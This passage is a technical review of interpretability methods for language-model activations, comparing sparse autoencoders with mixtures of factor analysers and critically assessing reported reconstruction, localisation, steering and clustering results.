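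To study disagreement between dictionaries, they compared SAEs of different designs. The SAEs' atoms matched poorly, as did their codes on random text, but their codes on the prompts for one manifold were arranged in very similar ways. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable atoms from different runs fill much the same region of activation space. However, the prompts for a manifold differ mainly in one quantity, so any two SAEs that reconstruct the activations well should arrange their codes for these prompts similarly. The disagreement also need not come from manifolds, since SAEs also disagreed in Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, where every factor was a single direction.

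The reply is plausible for days, colours and dates, and for steering along such concepts, but it explains only some of the evidence against SAEs. The SAE probes that Kantamneni and colleagues tested combined 16 or 128 atoms, so their weak results did not come from reading single directions. The atom that failed to respond to "short" involved the first letter of a word, which is a yes-or-no property rather than a continuous one. The problem Heap and colleagues found was that atoms from random networks were too easy to describe, not too hard.

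It could also become unfalsifiable, because after any failure someone could propose that the atoms belonged to an undiscovered group. A stricter version would predict that the same groups reappear in new training runs, and that changing a whole group shifts the output predictably in texts not used to find it.

### Sparse manifolds and blurred categories

Sparsity still holds in this model, but it applies to manifolds instead of atoms. Only a few manifolds are active at once, but each may need several coefficients, so L0 no longer equals the number of active concepts. An activation with four active three-dimensional concepts could have an L0 of 12 even in a perfect dictionary.

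The assumption that categories are sharply separated is less well supported. "Cold" and "chilly" are neighbouring stretches of one temperature manifold, and any boundary between them depends partly on vocabulary. The case is less clear for the days of the week. The researchers constructed the points between Wednesday and Thursday, so the smooth change in the output shows how the model responds to such points, not that ordinary text produces them. Text that mentions a day usually names one of the seven, so its activations could still form seven clusters arranged in a circle.

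Even where clusters exist, they may be a poor way to find the manifolds. SpaDE, the distance-based SAE from Hindupur and colleagues, describes activations by how close they are to reference points. If each activation is the sum of a temperature part and a day part, a reference point close to the data has to stand for a combination, such as "warm Tuesday". Bhalla and colleagues prove that when the two manifolds lie in spaces at right angles and the day part is never zero, a reference point close enough to the data can't also lie on the temperature manifold. With ten temperatures and seven days, reference points would have to cover 70 combinations, while tiling each manifold separately would need only 17 atoms.

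## Clusters with local factors in language models

A mixture of factor analysers gives each cluster a reference point and a few directions of its own along which activations vary. It therefore describes both which cluster an activation belongs to and how it differs from the others in that cluster, which a reference point alone can't describe. *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers* (Ghahramani and Hinton, 1996) presented the method as a way to cluster data and reduce their dimensions at the same time.

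### A region and a position within it

The model assumes that each activation comes from one of K regions, where region k has probability π_k. Given the region,

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its directions, and z and the noise are Gaussian, as in ordinary factor analysis. The noise variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ, which is the same for every region in the version described here. The activations of a region therefore form a stretched Gaussian cloud with covariance

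C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ.

Write N(x; μ, C) for the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance C. The density of all activations is then

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k), summed over the regions,

and training minimises the average of −log p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x belongs to region k is

R_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / p(x).

As an example, take two equally common regions in two dimensions, with a noise variance of 1 on each axis. Region A has its centre at (4, 0) and one direction, (0, 2), so its variances are 1 and 5. Region B has its centre at (0, 4) and the direction (2, 0), so its variances are 5 and 1. The activation (4, 2) decomposes as follows:

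1. It differs from the centre of A by (0, 2). Dividing each squared difference by the variance on that axis gives 4/5 = 0.8. For B, the difference is (4, −2), which gives 16/5 + 4/1 = 7.2.
2. The odds in favour of A are e^((7.2 − 0.8)/2), or about 25 to 1, so R_A is about 0.96.
3. The best estimate of the coordinates is ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k). For A this is (2 × 2)/(1 + 4) = 0.8.
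4. Region A rebuilds the activation as (4, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (4, 1.6) and treats the remaining (0, 0.4) as noise. Averaging this with B's version, weighted by the membership probabilities, gives about (3.97, 1.69).

With 32,000 regions and 10 directions in each, the dictionary has 352,000 vectors. If nearly all the membership goes to one region, only 11 coefficients differ much from zero. The code is sparse only because of the clusters, which limit each activation to the directions of its own region.

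When an activation's membership is divided between two regions, it is uncertain which region the activation came from. The reconstruction lies between the two regions rather than being their sum, so divided membership doesn't represent a combination of two themes. A text about a film on tennis therefore needs its own region, or a "films" region with a tennis direction.

### Narrow and broad regions

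Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained 12 such mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with 10 directions per region. They initialized each mixture with k-means centres and trained it on 100 million activations on text from the Pile, a large text collection.

A language model classified a sample of the regions as narrow or broad, based on 25 typical contexts for each region. A narrow region covers a specific pattern, often a single word such as "in", while a broad one covers a theme such as films or emotions. Three people agreed with the model on all 29 regions they checked.

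One narrow region contains the word "National". Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes continuations such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". One of the region's directions promotes "League", "Football" and "Hockey", and another promotes "Commission", "Committee" and "Congress". A broad region for genres has directions for fantasy, television series and detective stories.

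As the number of regions increased, the share of narrow ones rose in both networks. In Gemma the balance shifted towards narrow regions, while in Llama most regions remained broad even at 32,000. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning, possibly because of differences in normalisation and attention. Comparing two networks that differ in so many ways can't establish the cause. The same number of regions may also divide one network's activations more finely than the other's.

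Nearby regions often have related themes. Among 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared it with all three. Shafran and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen regions, so it's hard to say how much of this sharing reflects distance.

### Two readable parts or many unreadable ones

To compare mixtures with public SAEs, Shafran and colleagues decomposed 50 activations with each method and asked whether each part made sense in its context. On average, 75% of the active SAE atoms did not. They also computed

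interpretable fraction = total length of the interpretable parts / total length of all parts,

which was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

The difference is large, but the measure favours methods with few parts. A mixture has only a centre and a local offset. If the centre is nine times as long as the offset, an interpretable centre alone gives a score of 0.9. K-means has one part and would score 1 whenever its centre fitted the context. SAEs and the mixture were also judged differently. For SAEs, a language model judged whether an existing description of the atom was relevant to the context, so a bad description counted against the atom. For the local part of the mixture, people judged whether the activation had more in common with its neighbours in the region than with the region's most distant members.

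Reconstruction gives a different picture. The table shows the mean squared error on Wikipedia text, which is comparable only within a row:

| | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
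| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

A mixture with 1,000 regions and only 11,000 vectors does about as well as k-means with 32,000 centres, so the local directions evidently capture a lot of real structure. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs have the lower error in all settings, but their results include exceptions for Llama's layer 8 and for the largest mixture on Gemma's layer 18. On Llama's layer 8, the SAE has several times the error of k-means. That suggests a problem with that SAE or with how they applied it, and makes the other comparisons on that layer doubtful.

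### Finding and changing what the network uses

Two further tests involve interventions. In the localisation test, a method must find the part of an activation that carries a particular piece of information, such as the continent a place is in. Replacing that part with the corresponding part from another input should change the network's answer accordingly. Three of the test's four tasks come from the RAVEL benchmark and concern the continent, country and language of a place. The fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

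DBM and DAS are supervised methods. DBM learns which of a given set of coordinates to replace, and DAS learns a suitable subspace directly. The scores are accuracies in percent:

| | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
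| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE on every task and DBM on five of eight. However, Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures for this test, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs were trained on general text. Labels were used to select both the mixture's regions and directions and the SAE's atoms.

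The controls raise more doubt about whether the clusters matter. On RAVEL, a single factor analysis, with one centre and one set of directions for all activations, scored the same as the mixture. On MCQA it scored only about 35%, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. But the single model was far smaller, with only as many directions as one region of the mixture. PCA, which also has no regions, came within three points of the mixture on Gemma and beat it by almost four on Llama. A large enough set of global directions therefore seems to be sufficient for MCQA.

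For steering, Shafran and colleagues gave the networks the prompt "I think that" and moved the last activation towards a region's centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k.

With SAEs, they added a multiple of an atom instead. A language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept. The mixtures' median score was roughly double that of the SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

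The scores were low in absolute terms. In a preliminary test on one Gemma layer, the average was 0.24 for centres and 0.20 for SAE atoms, each with a spread of about 0.2. Some of the gap may also come from the descriptions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that when researchers label the atoms using datasets instead of language models, SAEs steer substantially better than earlier work had found.

In the same preliminary test, adding a centre as if it were a direction cut its score from 0.24 to 0.12. The benefit apparently comes from moving activations to a place where they normally lie. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for this in *MAxBench*. They tested ten methods on six concepts with many members, such as animals and countries. For each method, they drew random points from its representation of the concept, moved the network's activations towards them, and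 graded the resulting text. The score, again from 0 to 2, also rewards variety, so a method that produces only "dog" scores poorly.

On Gemma-3-1B, the best-matching region of a mixture scored 1.40 on average, and SAE atoms scored 0.99. A single factor analysis fitted to the concept's activations scored 1.58. Random points scattered in all directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39, almost the same as the mixture. SAE directions in this test started from the origin and had no centre, which may explain much of their disadvantage. On the other three networks, the random points did much worse, so the directions matter there as well as the centre.

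Results for the days of the week show how unreliable a single region can be:

| | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one region | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| SAE atoms | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Factor analysis on day activations | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |

When the researcher supplies the right activations, a single centre with a few directions describes the days well in every network. A mixture trained on general text has to find the grouping itself, and in Llama it may have split the days among several regions or merged them with something else. Appapogu and colleagues selected only one region per concept, so they can't tell these cases apart.

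### Regions without gaps

Natural clustering requires low density between groups, but a mixture can fit data well even without such gaps. For example, adding noise with variance 0.2 to centres that follow a bell curve with variance 0.8 gives exactly a bell curve with variance 1. A mixture with enough regions can therefore fit a single continuous cloud by covering it with many small, overlapping regions. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes such mixtures as a way to approximate curved manifolds by flat pieces, which also needs no gaps. Shafran and colleagues' regions became narrower as their number grew, and neighbouring regions often shared a theme. Both findings are as consistent with a continuous surface as with separate groups.

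Two regions may have no gap between them even when their centres are far apart. If two equally common Gaussian clouds on a line have the same standard deviation, their sum has two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At three standard deviations, the density halfway between the centres is still 64% of the density at the peaks.

Statisticians therefore distinguish the regions of a fitted mixture from clusters. *Mixture model modal clustering* (2016) recommends merging regions whose combined density has a single peak. To check a pair of regions, one can use a result from Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*. Every peak of a two-region mixture lies on the curve

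x(a) = [(1 − a)C₁⁻¹ + aC₂⁻¹]⁻¹ [(1 − a)C₁⁻¹μ₁ + aC₂⁻¹μ₂], with a running from 0 to 1.

The curve runs from one centre to the other, so a researcher only needs to look for a valley in the density along that curve, even in thousands of dimensions. The density should include all the other regions, because a third region may fill the valley.

A valley in the fitted density could still come from the Gaussian shape of the regions, so the test also needs real activations. One can project them onto the direction between two centres and apply Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of numbers has more than one peak. A direction chosen to separate a sample will tend to show a gap in that sample, so *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) chooses the direction on one half of the data and tests the other half. The sample must include all the activations between the two regions, since leaving them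 out would create a gap. *UniForCE* (2023) notes that the dip test can miss a real gap when one group is much larger than the other. This is a serious problem for text, where some words are thousands of times more common than others.

Shafran and colleagues report no test of this kind. Their results show that dividing activations into regions is useful, but they don't show that the activations fall into natural clusters.

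### Direct evidence of clusters

The idea that language-model activations form clusters predates this work. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), Cai, Huang and colleagues reported isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in models such as BERT. Earlier work had found that activations crowd into a narrow cone, but Cai and colleagues argued that they are isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions, when viewed more locally.

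*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) confirmed this only in part. After splitting activations with k-means and subtracting each group's average, it found an almost even spread in BERT and RoBERTa but not in GPT-2. An even spread after this procedure is weak evidence of clusters, because cutting one long cloud into slices and centring each slice would also make the remaining variation more even. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, show that a strictly even spread over the whole space rules out clusters, but an uneven spread doesn't prove that they exist.

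Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured grouping by word more directly. For 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, they recorded what share of an activation's nearest neighbours in Qwen3-8B came from the same noun. The share was close to 1 in early and middle layers. It fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the last layers when there were many different nouns, which is still far above chance.

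Activations for one word stay together through much of the network, but that doesn't require gaps between the groups. If points fill a line evenly, with one label on the left half and another on the right, almost every point has neighbours with its own label. Grouping by word is expected in early layers because the network starts from one fixed vector per token, so the gaps there come from the vocabulary rather than from anything the network has learned about meaning. The decline in this grouping in later layers makes sense if the last layers mainly represent the next word, which varies with the context.

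The best evidence of density peaks comes from a narrow task. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) looked for peaks in the activations of models answering multiple-choice questions. In one model given example questions in its prompt, about 80% of the data formed five large peaks between layers 40 and 77. In each of four of these peaks, over 90% of the questions had the same answer letter. When a model was uncertain, the density was flatter and had fewer peaks. These results don't show that ordinary text forms clusters, because a task with four possible answers resembles image classification, where training on a few labels produces clusters.

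*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 readable clusters in the small language model Pythia-14M, and they remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the 510 had a matching SAE atom. The clusters group susceptibilities, which measure how parts of the model respond to small changes in the data, so they aren't evidence of gaps between activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the opposite view, a smooth manifold divided into regions, one for each token, where that token is the best match. A good fit from a mixture model doesn't show which view is correct.

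### Factors that belong to one region

The mixture makes it hard to see which factors the regions share, whether or not the gaps exist. Some of the directions that Shafran and colleagues found track letter case and punctuation, which matter in almost every kind of text. An SAE can learn one atom for capital letters from all its training data, while a mixture has to learn the direction again in each region, and nothing in the model connects the copies. With 32,000 regions and 100 million activations, each region has only about 3,000 activations to learn from on average.

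Comparing individual axes between regions won't reliably reveal the copies. As in ordinary factor analysis, the data don't fix the axes, so two blends of the "fantasy" and "detective" directions would fit the genre region as well as the original two. Shafran and colleagues accept that only the subspace has a definite meaning, though they label single directions as semantic or syntactic. People agreed only moderately on those labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

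Comparing subspaces doesn't require choosing axes. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions has on average 10/2,304, or about 0.4%, of its squared length inside a given region's ten-dimensional subspace. A direction that lies mostly inside the subspaces of hundreds of regions would stand out and be a good candidate for a shared factor. One hint that such directions exist is Shafran and colleagues' remark that a region's directions often promote their sub-topic even when added to activations from outside the region.

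Other models still share factors explicitly. In one statistical variant, all regions use the same set of directions but differ in where they lie and how they vary within the space those directions span. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an activation as a sum of components from a few low-dimensional subspaces, which are available to every input rather than tied to regions.

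*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses both clusters and a shared dictionary. It groups the inputs and gives each group a list of the SAE atoms it may use, and these lists can overlap. In preliminary experiments, refitting the whole dictionary separately for each group gave worse reconstruction of new data and less sparse codes than the original SAE. This is weak evidence that learning factors locally makes them worse, though smaller training sets alone could explain the result.
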